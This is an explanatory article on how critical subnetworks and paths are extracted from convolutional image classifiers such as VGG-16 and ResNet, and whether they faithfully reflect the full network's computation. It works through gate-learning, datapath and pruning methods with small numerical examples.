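# Critical Subnetworks and Paths in Convolutional Networks: How They Are Found and Whether They Are Faithful

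## What a critical subnetwork is

A convolutional neural network is a program for processing images. Its behaviour depends on millions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the network performs its task well. A network trained as a classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for each class in a fixed list, such as "deer" or "horse". Much of the network may be unnecessary for scoring any one photograph. A critical subnetwork is a small set of the network's parts that still gives nearly the same scores when the rest is switched off.

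Researchers look for these selections to learn how a trained network arrives at its answers. Wang, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, call them routing paths, while recent papers mostly call them circuits. "Path" is a little misleading, since the selection is rarely a single chain. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, define a pathway as a union of many routes from input to output, and *NPC* (2022) represents it as a sequence of sets of neurons, one for each layer. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, give the hypothetical example of a crocodile circuit, in which filters that detect scales, sharp teeth and long snouts are joined through particular neurons in later layers.

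### From pixels to class scores

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2015) introduced VGG-16, a convenient example because much of the work on critical paths uses it. Its input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, stored as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue.

The first convolutional layer has 64 filters. Each filter consists of three kernels, one per colour grid, and each kernel is a 3-by-3 square of weights. The kernel slides across its grid, and at every position the network multiplies the nine weights by the nine numbers underneath and adds up the products. It then sums the results of the three kernels at each position and adds a constant called the bias. This produces one new grid, called a channel (many papers say "feature map"). The 64 filters produce 64 channels, which are the input to the second layer,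 so each filter there has 64 kernels. Deep in the network, a filter has 512 kernels.

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, write the operation in a form close to this:

$$A^{l}_{c} \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{C} w^{l}_{c,k} * A^{l-1}_{k} \;+\; b^{l}_{c}$$

Here $A^{l}_{c}$ is channel $c$ of layer $l$, $C$ is the number of incoming channels, $w^{l}_{c,k}$ is the kernel that links incoming channel $k$ to outgoing channel $c$, the star is the sliding multiplication, and $b^{l}_{c}$ is the bias. Deleting the whole right-hand side removes a filter and its channel, while deleting one term of the sum removes only a single kernel, which is one connection between two channels.

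Each convolution is followed by a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would amount to one linear operation. ReLU also makes many activations exactly zero for a given image. A unit whose activation is zero is "dead" for that image, and Khakzar and colleagues interpret this as the absence of whatever pattern the unit detects. Every few layers, VGG-16 also shrinks its grids by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest number in each small block.

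Filters become more specialised with depth. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Yu, Qin and Chen, 2018) found that most filters in the late layers of a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, responded mainly to a single class. Early filters responded to edges and colours, which every class shares.

Thirteen convolutional layers are followed by three fully connected ones, in which every output depends on every input. The last of these gives one number per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into probabilities that add up to one:

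$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The other common architecture is the residual network, or ResNet, introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). In each block of a ResNet, a short stack of layers computes a function $F(x)$ of its input $x$, and a shortcut adds the input back, channel by channel, so the block's output is $F(x) + x$. This makes it harder to remove parts of the network, because switching off a channel of $F(x)$ still leaves the shortcut's copy of the input in the matching channel of the sum.

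### Masks, and the search for a small one

To describe a subnetwork, give each unit of the network a 1 if it stays and a 0 if it goes. The list of ones and zeros is a mask. Multiplying each unit's activation by its entry in the mask leaves the kept units alone and sets the others to zero. The general problem, much as Khakzar and colleagues state it, is then

$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^N} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x),\, f(x;\, m \odot a)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|m\|_0 \le \kappa$$

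where $f(x)$ is the full network's output for image $x$, $a$ holds the activations of all $N$ units, $m \odot a$ is those activations after masking, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the two outputs lie apart. The term $\|m\|_0$ counts the ones in the mask, and $\kappa$ caps that count. The cap is essential, since keeping every neuron loses no information at all, a trivial solution that *NPC* points out.

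Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, penalise the subnetwork's size instead of capping it. They minimise the squared change in the prediction plus $\lambda$ times the number of units kept. At the optimum, a unit stays only if removing it would increase the squared change by at least $\lambda$.

Both versions compare the subnetwork's output with the full network's output, not with the correct label. If the full network mistakes a deer for a horse, a good subnetwork makes the same mistake.

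The weights stay frozen during the search. Hamblin and colleagues write this as an explicit constraint that each weight either keeps its trained value or becomes zero. Ordinary pruning, which engineers use to make networks smaller and faster, usually alternates between removing weights and retraining the rest to make up for the loss. Retraining makes sense for compression, but it would defeat the purpose of explanation because the retrained weights could carry out the task in a new way, and the result would be evidence about a different network.

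The work of Yu and colleagues is a borderline case because they aimed to compress the network but did not retrain it. For each class, they kept 10% of the filters in the last six convolutional layers (52 of 512 per layer) and used the resulting subnetwork as a detector for that class alone. On average, it accepted 98.6% of images in the class and wrongly accepted 11.0% of other images. However, they had to set the logit layer's biases to zero, so the subnetwork did not run exactly as trained. They also kept the earlier layers whole, so about 35% of a standard VGG-16's channels remain.

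There are too many possible masks to try them all and take the best. The convolutional layers of VGG-16 have 2 × 64 + 2 × 128 + 3 × 256 + 6 × 512 = 4,224 channels. A mask keeps or removes each channel, so there are $2^{4224}$ masks, or roughly $3.6 \times 10^{1271}$. Fixing the size in advance barely helps, because there are still about $10^{594}$ ways to choose 422 channels, a tenth of the total. Cao and colleagues class the problem as NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network.

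Every practical method therefore approximates. Some replace the on-off switches with continuous gates and adjust those by gradient descent, while others score every unit separately and keep the highest-scoring ones, which replaces an infeasible search with sorting. The score must be chosen carefully. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which shares its title with the paper by Cao and colleagues, warns that the most strongly activated neurons need not be the ones a prediction depends on, using the example of a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog and a neuron that detects balls. Even a well-designed score has a deeper weakness, because the effect of removing two units together can be very different from the sum of their separate effects.

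### Which behaviour, and which parts

The formula leaves open what $f$ is, what counts as a unit, and what "switched off" means, and methods differ on all of these.

Critical subnetworks differ in the behaviour they are meant to preserve. Wang and colleagues extract a separate subnetwork for each image, and on VGG-16 they needed on average only 13.51% of the channels to preserve the top prediction. A subnetwork for one image can be small because it doesn't have to handle any others. Yu and colleagues target a whole class. Anani and colleagues describe the more general approach, in which the researcher collects a set of images that share some concept (a concept dataset) and looks for the parts of the network that matter across the set. Hamblin and colleagues target one filter inside the network rather than the classification. They look for the earlier connections that produce the filter's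 activations, so they can ignore everything after it.

The parts can be coarse or fine. The finest natural unit is the single neuron, meaning one position in one channel, but the first layer of VGG-16 alone has 3.2 million of those. Cao and colleagues therefore select whole channels, reasoning that the neurons in a channel share the same weights and so detect the same pattern at different places in the image. Channels are the usual choice, but knowing that two channels belong to the subnetwork does not show whether one feeds the other. Selecting kernels does show this, but requires a much larger search (VGG-16 has about 1.6 million kernels). The same issue has come up for vision transformers, a newer type of image network that uses a mechanism called attention instead of convolution. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Žukowska et al. (2026) select connections because, they argue, earlier circuit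 methods for vision identify relevant components without modelling the connections between them. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) define a circuit as any subgraph of the network's computation graph and let the user choose what the nodes and edges stand for.

Switching off part of a network usually means setting its activations to zero, though some researchers replace them with average activations or with activations recorded from another image. This choice can change whether a subnetwork counts as critical.

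### Sufficient is not the same as necessary

To see how removing channels can affect a prediction, suppose the last layer of a network has two channels, A and B, that both detect deer heads. On one photograph, each adds 6 to the logit for "deer". The only other likely class is "horse", whose logit is 4 whether or not A and B are removed.

| Channels left on | Deer logit | Horse logit | Probability of "deer" |
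|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 | 4 | 0.9997 |
| A only, or B only | 6 | 4 | 0.88 |
| neither | 0 | 4 | 0.02 |

Either channel alone is sufficient to keep the answer "deer". Neither is necessary, because the answer changes only when both are removed from the full network. Under a stricter test, where the subnetwork has to match the original probability to within a percentage point, 0.88 fails and both channels must stay.

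If the horse logit rises to 8 and nothing else changes, "deer" still wins with both channels on, 12 to 8, but loses with only one on, 6 to 8. Each channel is now necessary and no longer sufficient by itself. Whether a unit is necessary therefore depends on the image and the logits of competing classes, as well as on the pattern the unit detects.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the first arrangement an OR gate and the second an AND gate. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025), also about language models, draws the same distinction by function. A circuit that duplicates work done elsewhere is sufficient but not necessary, while a circuit that performs one step of a longer operation is necessary but not sufficient.

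In the OR case, a search for the smallest mask tends to miss backups. Once A is in the mask, B adds little, so the search tends to drop B. It could just as well have kept B and dropped A. Someone who sees only the result might conclude that A is where the network detects deer heads, even though deleting A from the full network changes nothing. Testing combinations of removals could in principle find every backup, but Chen and colleagues note that this makes the search intractable again.

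This happens in real networks. Cao and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, with five convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and extracted two subnetworks for the same picture of a deer. The two scored almost equally well on the objective, but each contained a different deer-head channel.

Definitions in this literature can shift between necessity and sufficiency. Wang and colleagues define critical channels as those whose removal would badly hurt performance, which is necessity. Their search, however, looks for a subnetwork that preserves the prediction when run by itself, which is sufficiency. When channels are redundant, passing one test does not guarantee passing the other.

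### What a subnetwork adds to a heat map

The more familiar way to explain an image classifier is a heat map, which colours the input's pixels by how much they mattered to the answer. For the deer photograph, it would presumably highlight the head. This is useful, especially if it highlights the background instead. But the highlighted area could look the same whether the network relied on channel A, channel B or both, and it wouldn't show which earlier channels A was built from. A subnetwork identifies where in the network the computation happens.

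Hamblin and colleagues make a similar criticism of methods that display what a feature responds to. Those methods do not explain how the network constructs the feature, or whether two images excite it through the same computation. The paper's example is a car detector that earlier researchers had traced by hand to detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. The resulting diagram is persuasive, but it leaves out all the other connections into the car detector. It does not show why they can be left out, or how much of the detector's original response would remain without them. A mask makes it possible to measure how much remains, by running the network with only the chosen kernels and comparing the activations with those of the full network.

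A mask only lists locations, and a location such as "channel 212 of layer 11" explains nothing until someone works out what that channel detects. To find this out for the top three filters on their cat path, Yu and colleagues generated an artificial image for each filter that excites it as strongly as possible. All three images showed cat-like patterns.

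## Learning a gate for every channel

Gradient descent works by making small adjustments, so it can't learn a switch that is only on or off. In 2018, Wang and colleagues instead gave every channel of a trained network a continuously adjustable control gate and optimized all the gates together for a single image. They named the method Distillation Guided Routing. Several later papers build on it or use it as a baseline.

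### Thirty steps on one image

A gate is a number λ that multiplies its channel. At 1 the channel is unchanged, at 0.5 it has half its strength, and at 0 it is gone. VGG-16 has 4,224 convolutional channels and therefore 4,224 gates. The method looks for the gates that solve

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; -\sum_{i} p_i \log q_i \;+\; \gamma \sum_{k} |\lambda_k|$$

where $p_i$ is the full network's probability for class $i$ and $q_i$ is the gated network's probability for the same class. The first term is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two sets of probabilities agree. It comes from knowledge distillation, a technique in which engineers train a small network to reproduce a larger network's probabilities. Here the "small network" is the large one with its gates partly closed. The second term, the L1 penalty, adds up all the gates, and $\gamma$ sets how much that total matters. Wang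 and colleagues rule out negative gates because these would flip the sign of a channel's activations and drastically change what later layers receive.

The procedure is short:

1. Run the full network on the image and record its probabilities and its top class.
2. Set every gate to 1.
3. Run the gated network and move each gate a small step in the direction that lowers the objective. The learning rate is 0.1, the penalty weight $\gamma$ is 0.05, and a momentum of 0.9 carries most of each step's motion over into the next.
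4. Reset any gate below 0 to 0 and any gate above 10 to 10.
5. If the top class is still the original one and the objective is the lowest so far, save the gates.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until there have been 30 steps, then return the saved gates.

If none of the 30 steps keeps the top class, the method returns all gates at 1, which leaves the full network. Otherwise, the channels with gates above zero form the path. Wang and colleagues also use the list of gate values as a representation of the image, to group images and to detect manipulated ones.

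### Why the gates fall to zero

At the start, the gated network is identical to the full network, so the cross-entropy is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The first step therefore depends only on the penalty, which lowers every gate from 1 to 0.995. The prediction then begins to drift, and the cross-entropy term starts to counteract the decline of the gates causing the drift.

An L1 penalty has the same slope, $\gamma$, at every positive gate value, so a gate can settle above zero only where lowering it further would raise the cross-entropy by at least $\gamma = 0.05$ per unit of gate. Any other gate keeps falling until it reaches the lower limit. A squared penalty would have a slope of $2\gamma\lambda$, which shrinks as the gate approaches zero, so unneeded gates would become small but never quite reach zero.

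Whether the gate of a completely useless channel reaches zero within 30 steps depends on the settings. Without momentum, the penalty would lower the gate by 0.005 per step, leaving it at 0.85 after 30 steps. With the standard form of momentum, it reaches zero at step 29. The share of channels that the method keeps therefore depends partly on the step count and the penalty weight, not only on the network.

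The rule for choosing among the saved steps also heavily favours small gates. On VGG-16 the penalty starts at 0.05 × 4,224, or about 211, while the cross-entropy would be only 6.9 even if the gated network spread its probability evenly over 1,000 classes. The saved step with the lowest objective is therefore almost always the one with the smallest sum of gates. The top-class check is the main safeguard against returning a badly distorted prediction, but it protects only one of the 1,000 classes.

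The gates' starting values also affect the path. Khakzar and colleagues found that random values led to paths that drifted away from the channels the image had originally activated. Even when the gates started at 1, about 8% of the top tenth of units had been dead in the full network.

### Gates above 1

Wang and colleagues let the gates amplify channels as well as remove them, to compensate for the way gating changes the distribution of activations. This change can be large. If every gate in VGG-16's 13 convolutional layers were set to 0.9, the logits would shrink to roughly $0.9^{13}$, or about a quarter, of their original size (ignoring biases), and the softmax would produce much flatter probabilities. Closing most of the gates similarly reduces the input to later layers, and amplifying the remaining channels restores it.

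This makes the gated network less faithful to the original. For any nonnegative gate $\lambda$, $\lambda \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda z)$, so a gate of 2 on a channel has the same effect as doubling its filter's weights and bias. Gating is therefore a mild form of retraining, in which the proportions within each filter stay fixed but its overall strength can change. The method fits 4,224 of these strengths to a single image.

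In the earlier example, two deer-head channels, A and B, each add 6 to the "deer" logit. A gate of 2 on A and 0 on B keeps the logit at 12 and the probability at 0.9997. The L1 penalty is also unchanged, since 2 + 0 = 1 + 1. If A contributed 7 and B contributed 5, closing B and raising A's gate to about 1.71 would keep the logit at 12 with a smaller penalty than leaving both gates at 1. The objective would then favor a path that includes A but not B, with A amplified beyond its strength in the full network.

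If A were simply switched on, the probability would be 0.88. The same gap can appear whenever someone thresholds the gates into an on/off mask, which Wang and colleagues describe as one way to read off the path. The top-class check is done with the fitted gate values, so it doesn't guarantee the same top class when those channels run at their normal strength.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses a more restrained way to correct the output. It learns on-off masks for transformers, the architecture behind most language models, and finds that the masked models' probabilities are often badly calibrated, so it rescales and shifts the final logits. This can still hide a change in confidence, but it doesn't alter the relative strength of units inside the circuit.

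### The compression results of 2018

Wang and colleagues tested the method on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They repeated the test on two other networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and reported the results in the supplementary material. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

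| Network | Method | Channels kept | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | full network | 100% | 89.99% |
| | Distillation Guided Routing | 13.51% | 88.54% |
| | greedy, by activation size | 88.77% | 84.85% |
| | greedy, by weight size | 89.23% | 85.42% |
| AlexNet | full network | 100% | 78.65% |
| | Distillation Guided Routing | 22.43% | 77.21% |
| | greedy, by activation size | 88.13% | 71.71% |
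| | greedy, by weight size | 93.20% | 73.68% |
| ResNet-50 | full network | 100% | 92.58% |
| | Distillation Guided Routing | 12.02% | 89.14% |
| | greedy, by activation size | 72.32% | 87.32% |

The table omits top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring class is correct, because each method may only return gates that keep the full network's top class. Top-1 accuracy is therefore 70.79% for every VGG-16 row. Top-5 accuracy could fall, but on VGG-16 it fell by only 1.45 points with an average of about 571 channels left.

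The ResNet-50 figure is not directly comparable because Wang and colleagues placed gates only on the outputs of its 16 blocks, after the shortcut has been added. This avoids the problem of the shortcut's leftover copy, but the channels inside each block have no gates, so 12.02% is a share of a much coarser set of units.

One of the two greedy baselines ranks by the size of the weights and the other by the size of the activations. Each removes the lowest 2%, ranks what is left, and repeats until the top class changes. On VGG-16 they kept about 89%, so they typically stopped after five or six rounds.

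These baselines are weak. Their search ends as soon as one removal changes the top class, even if the next few removals would have brought the original class back. Distillation Guided Routing needs only one of its 30 steps to give the original class. It can also amplify channels, which the baselines can't. Neither baseline's score measures a channel's effect on the output, and one of the scores, weight size, doesn't depend on the image.

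The stopping rule probably also explains why the baselines have lower top-5 accuracy despite keeping over six times as many channels. They stop just before the predicted class changes, when the probabilities are already distorted, and nothing in their ranking corrects the distortion. The 2018 results are good evidence that small gated subnetworks exist for most images. However, the comparison changes the score, the stopping rule and the permitted gate values at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from learning the gates. A stronger baseline would rank channels by their effect on the prediction and continue past the first change of class.

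### Removing the critical channels

A subnetwork that works by itself may still be unnecessary to the full network, as the backup deer-head channel showed. Wang and colleagues therefore also ran the opposite experiment. They started with the full VGG-16, with every gate at 1, and switched off only the channels that had received the largest gates for the given image.

Switching off the top 1% of an image's critical channels lowered top-1 accuracy by 33.84 points, from 70.79% to about 37%, and top-5 accuracy by 26.92 points. The top 1% is only 0.13% of all channels, or about six out of 4,224. Switching off all the critical channels brought accuracy close to zero, even though the other 86% of the network was left on.

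This is the more persuasive of the two results because the final test uses the gates only to choose which channels to remove. It shows that the critical channels are jointly necessary, as well as sufficient (with their fitted gates). But the 34-point drop needs a baseline, such as the effect of removing six random channels from the same layers. If many of the largest gates belong to early layers, whose channels serve every class, removing them might damage the prediction for almost any image, and the result would be weak evidence about this image's particular path. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of vision transformers, includes this kind of control by shuffling each learned mask within each part of the network, so that the random circuit has as many units in each part as the real one.

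### One set of gates for a whole class

A path fitted to one image can depend on that image's peculiarities. *Interpretable Disentanglement of Neural Networks by Extracting Class-Specific Subnetwork* (Wang, Hu and Su, 2019) reduced this risk by learning one set of gates for each ImageNet class. Each pass through the data uses all of the class's roughly 1,000 training images and an equal number drawn from other classes. The gated network only has to match the full network's yes-or-no probability for the class, which is the sigmoid of the class's logit, instead of all 1,000 class probabilities. The L1 penalty is the same as before, and the final subnetwork may keep at most half the channels.

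The 2019 paper tested these subnetworks indirectly, by computing heat maps from them instead of from the full network and measuring how well the maps located the object. For the simplest gradient heat map, the localisation error fell from 48.01% to 44.21% on VGG-16 and from 49.20% to 41.64% on ResNet-50. But on ResNet-50, two of the six heat-map methods did worse with the subnetwork, including the widely used Grad-CAM, whose error rose from 42.63% to 45.14%. Better heat maps would also be only indirect evidence that the subnetwork computes what the full network computes, because a subnetwork specialised in one class could produce a cleaner map just by having lost the channels for everything else.

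### Datapaths

In the same year as Distillation Guided Routing, a team that shared one of its authors, Hang Su, approached the problem as one of choosing a subset. Mengchen Liu and colleagues, in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), wanted to show experts why a slightly altered photograph of a panda fools a network, and built a visual tool that displays the critical channels layer by layer. They call these channels and their connections a datapath. In the 2020 version of the work, by Cao and colleagues, the objective is

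$$F_{opt} = \arg\min_{F_s \subseteq F} \; \big(p(x) - p(x; F_s)\big)^2 + \lambda\,|F_s|$$

where $F$ is the set of all channels, $F_s$ is the chosen subset, $p(x)$ is the full network's prediction and $p(x; F_s)$ is the prediction when only the subset is active. The 2018 version has $|F_s|^2$ in place of $|F_s|$.

Since nobody can search all the subsets, Liu and colleagues simplified the problem in stages. They treated each layer separately, choosing its critical channels while every other layer stayed whole, and then pooled the choices. Next, they replaced each yes-or-no choice with a number $z_j$ between 0 and 1. Gradient descent could have taken over at that point, but it would have needed a new pass through the network for every step. They avoided this by approximating the change in the prediction as a sum of separate effects:

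$$p(x) - p(x; z) \;\approx\; \sum_j (1 - z_j)\, s_j, \qquad s_j = a_j \cdot \frac{\partial p}{\partial a_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of channel $j$, and the derivative measures how sensitive the prediction is to that activation. A single backward pass computes every $s_j$. Squaring the sum and adding the penalty produces a quadratic problem, which standard numerical software solves quickly.

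The approximation that makes the method fast also ignores any interaction between channels, such as one serving as a backup for another. Channels in a layer then differ only in $s_j$, so the optimisation in effect ranks them by activation times gradient. The method also chooses each layer's channels with all other layers intact, so it does not guarantee that the channels selected across all layers, run by themselves, give the original prediction.

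It can still find informative channels. For the photograph of the Shetland sheepdog, the datapath's top five channels did not include the strongly activated ball detector. Four responded to features such as the dog's ears and head. The other responded to white stripes with dark edges, which puzzled the researchers until they looked at more photographs and noticed that these dogs have a white strip between their eyes.

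Cao and colleagues dropped the layer-by-layer shortcut and the approximation. They built the numbers $z_j$ into the network and trained them by stochastic gradient descent, following Wang and colleagues. They also replaced the squared count with the plain count, giving an L1 penalty that makes a small subset easier to reach. Their method is close to Distillation Guided Routing, except that $z_j$ can't exceed 1, so channels can be weakened but never amplified. Extraction takes a few minutes per datapath.

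Cao and colleagues also tried to deal with interchangeable channels, which can make two similar images appear more different than they are. They added a penalty on the distance between the datapaths of the images they wanted to compare. Solving for all the images together made it hard to preserve every prediction, so they handled the images in sequence, drawing each new datapath towards the earlier ones.

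This is sensible for comparing images, but it builds in some of the overlap between the resulting datapaths. The same caution applies to their test against Distillation Guided Routing on ResNet-101. Their method scored higher on nine of ten classes and tied on the strictest version of the score in the tenth, but the score measured how often a manipulated image's datapath showed an expected pattern of divergence and convergence. The distance penalty is meant to bring out that pattern, so the test doesn't show which method's path is closer to the network's actual computation.

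### Learned masks in 2025 and 2026

All the methods so far compare only outputs, so a subnetwork that reaches the right probabilities by an unusual route passes as easily as one that follows the original computation. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, compare the layers in between as well. Their learned mask covers the image's pixels and not the network's channels. For each image, they train a small auxiliary network, which takes seconds, to produce a mask $m$ that hides as much of the image as possible. The main term of its objective is

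$$\mathcal{L}_{act} = \sum_{\ell} \alpha_\ell \; d\big(\phi_\ell(x),\, \phi_\ell(m \odot x)\big)$$

where $\phi_\ell(x)$ is the classifier's activations at layer $\ell$ for the full image, $m \odot x$ is the masked image, $d$ measures the distance between the two sets of activations, and $\alpha_\ell$ weights the layer. Further terms preserve the top class and the other probabilities, keep the mask small, push its values towards 0 or 1, and discourage scattered specks. A last term requires the classifier to give the same answer when random noise fills the hidden area.

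Suhail and colleagues extract the circuit afterwards, without optimising it. They run the classifier on the masked image and keep the channels with the highest activation energy in each block, where energy is the square root of the sum of a channel's squared activations. They score a connection between two channels by multiplying the total size of the kernel's weights by the energy of the source channel, and they trace gradients backwards as a second guide.

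The paper chooses channels by activation, and the sheepdog example showed the risk of doing that. The mask partly addresses this problem, because a ball detector has nothing to detect once the ball is hidden. In one of the paper's examples, the classifier labels a photograph "window shade" although there is a bird in the foreground, and the mask removes the bird. But the paper doesn't run the classifier with only the selected channels switched on, so it doesn't test its claim that the circuit is enough to produce the prediction.

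The masked image also doesn't seem to reproduce the original computation very closely. For a photograph of an Entlebucher, a Swiss dog breed, the mask leaves about 5% of the pixels, and ResNet-18's confidence rises from 0.26 to 0.53. In another example, confidence in "jackfruit" rises from 0.62 to 0.92. The paper attributes the increase for the dog to the removal of irrelevant background, which is plausible, but one term of the objective was meant to keep the probabilities the same. Most of the evidence comes from individual images, and the weights of the objective's seven terms vary widely between them (the weight on mask size ranges from 5.3 to 80 in the comparisons with Grad-CAM). It is therefore hard to tell how the method would perform on thousands of images with one fixed setting.

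Researchers still learn masks over channels, now often with strict on-off switches. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) attach a hidden number to every filter or neuron of a frozen network. The unit is on if the number is zero or higher and off if it is negative. Because a hard switch gives gradient descent no signal, they use a straight-through estimator, which runs the network with the hard switch but treats the switch as smooth when calculating gradients. Hard switches remove the two weaknesses of continuous gates, since no channel can exceed its normal strength and the optimiser evaluates exactly the network that the researchers extract.

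De Moura Matos and colleagues extract subnetworks to reduce bias rather than to explain the full network. Networks often learn shortcuts, such as relying on an attribute that happens to accompany the correct label in most of the training images. The researchers look for a subnetwork that predicts the label while carrying as little information as possible about the misleading attribute. Their objective has no penalty on size, and it compares the subnetwork's output with the correct label instead of the full network's answer. They report that the extracted subnetworks are competitive with the best debiasing methods, with the original weights unchanged.

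This success shows that masks can be misleading explanations. A biased network can contain a less biased subnetwork, so a mask can bring out behaviour that the full network doesn't show. Freezing the weights therefore doesn't ensure that a subnetwork reflects the original computation. Distillation Guided Routing checks this only by comparing the two networks' outputs on a single image, and many different sets of channels can pass that check.

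## How pruning can keep units the image never activated

A subnetwork can reproduce a prediction using units that were inactive in the original run. Khakzar and colleagues raised this objection to pruning-based paths in 2021. A unit is often inactive, or "dead", because negative inputs from other active units outweigh its positive inputs. If a search removes those inhibiting units, the dead unit's input can rise above zero and activate it. The subnetwork then relies on a signal that the full network never produced for this image. Khakzar and colleagues call such a path an artificial construct because it doesn't reflect how the network encoded the image.

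### A network with four units

A network with two inputs and four units is enough to show the problem:

$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1), \quad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2), \quad b_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_2), \quad b_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(a_1 - 2a_2)$$

The output is $b_1 + b_2$. When both inputs are 1, the units $a_1$, $a_2$ and $b_1$ all equal 1. The input to $b_2$ is 1 − 2 = −1, so $b_2$ is dead. The output is therefore 1, and all of it comes from $x_2$ through $a_2$ and $b_1$.

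Keeping only $a_2$ and $b_1$ preserves this route and gives 1. Keeping only $a_1$ and $b_2$ also gives 1, because without $a_2$ the input to $b_2$ rises from −1 to 1. The two masks are the same size and match the original output exactly, so the pruning objective rates them equally. They differ as soon as the inputs change:

| Units kept | $x_1=1,\ x_2=1$ | $x_1=1.2,\ x_2=1$ | $x_1=1,\ x_2=1.2$ | $x_1=3,\ x_2=1$ |
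|---|---|---|---|---|
| all four | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| $a_2$ and $b_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 |
| $a_1$ and $b_2$ | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | 3 |

In the second and third columns, the full network's output depends on $x_2$ but not $x_1$, while the reverse is true of the subnetwork with the newly active unit. In the last column, $x_1$ is more than twice $x_2$, which makes $b_2$ active, and neither subnetwork matches the full network.

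A search that had to match the output for both of the first two columns would reject $a_1$ and $b_2$. In the doctoral thesis *Rethinking Feature Attribution for Neural Network Explanation*, Khakzar (2023) points out that the pruning literature is mostly about preserving a network's behaviour on an entire dataset. A path for a single image has to match only one output.

### A pruning algorithm designed to go wrong

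To show that this can happen in a large network, Khakzar and colleagues wrote a "pathological" greedy algorithm that deliberately favours irrelevant paths:

1. Start with every unit switched on.
2. Score each unit by activation times gradient, the estimate of a unit's effect that Liu and colleagues used for datapaths, and ignore the sign.
3. Ignore all units that score zero, and remove the lowest-scoring of the others.
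4. Run the reduced network, recompute the scores, and repeat until the subnetwork is small enough.

Step 3 makes the algorithm pathological. A dead unit has zero activation, so its score is zero and ordinary pruning would remove it first. Step 3 exempts it, so the algorithm removes active units around it instead, which may eventually cause the dead unit to activate. Its score is then nonzero, and the algorithm can remove it like any other unit.

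In the four-unit network, $a_2$ and $b_1$ each score 1. The other two score zero, $b_2$ because it is inactive and $a_1$ because its only route to the output goes through $b_2$. If the algorithm breaks the tie by removing $a_2$, then $b_1$'s activation falls to zero, $b_2$ becomes active and the output stays at 1. If it removes $b_1$ instead, the output falls to zero, so even an algorithm built to find the wrong path doesn't always preserve the output.

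The algorithm shows that matching the output with few units doesn't guarantee that those units took part in the original computation, but it is much weaker evidence about ordinary pruning. Without the exemption in step 3, the same scores would lead the algorithm to remove all the dead units before any unit that affects the output. Removing a dead unit changes nothing downstream, so no other dead unit would become active in the meantime. Any subnetwork smaller than the set of originally active units could then be free of units that only became active during pruning. A ranking that ignores the image, such as one by weight size, doesn't guarantee that the dead units are removed first.

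The algorithm also stops at a chosen size without checking the output. Each removal should do little damage, but small errors can accumulate over many removals. Khakzar and colleagues say the resulting paths give the same response as the full network, but they report no figure for how closely the outputs match.

### How many units wake in VGG-16

Khakzar and colleagues extracted paths from VGG-16 for 1,000 ImageNet images, kept 10% of the units, and counted how many of those had been dead in the full network. About 69% of the units kept by the pathological algorithm had been dead. For Distillation Guided Routing, the gate-learning method of Wang and colleagues, the figure was about 8% when every gate started at 1 and higher when the gates started at random values between 0 and 1. All the pruning-based methods also kept some originally dead units when they kept 20% or 1% of the units.

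Khakzar puts the average share of active neurons in a VGG network at roughly 60%, which leaves about 40% dead. If that holds for these images, about 40% of the units in a randomly chosen path would be originally dead, which gives a baseline for these percentages. The pathological algorithm's share is well above the baseline, as intended, while the share for Distillation Guided Routing with gates starting at 1 is only about a fifth of it.

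The algorithm can only remove a unit that has become active, so the 69% may include some dead units that never became active. But most dead units must have become active at some stage. The dead units that survived make up 6.9% of the network (69% of the 10% kept), so about 33% of the network's units must have started dead and been removed later.

### Why the gates' starting value matters

When every gate starts at 1, every dead unit is still dead in the first run. The cross-entropy term has no effect on a dead unit's gate, since multiplying zero by a different number still gives zero. Only the size penalty affects the gate, pushing it down.

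Moderate shrinking doesn't activate any new units either, as long as the gates shrink together. If all the gates in a layer fall to 0.8, the positive and negative parts of the next layer's inputs shrink by the same factor, and (ignoring biases) no sum changes sign. An inactive unit becomes active when the gates on its inhibitors fall much further than the gates on the units that excite it. For $b_2$ to become active, the gate on $a_1$ must be more than twice the gate on $a_2$. A search that starts with all gates at 1 tends to move away from this condition, because the need to match the output keeps the gate on $a_2$ high, while the gate on $a_1$ is free to fall.

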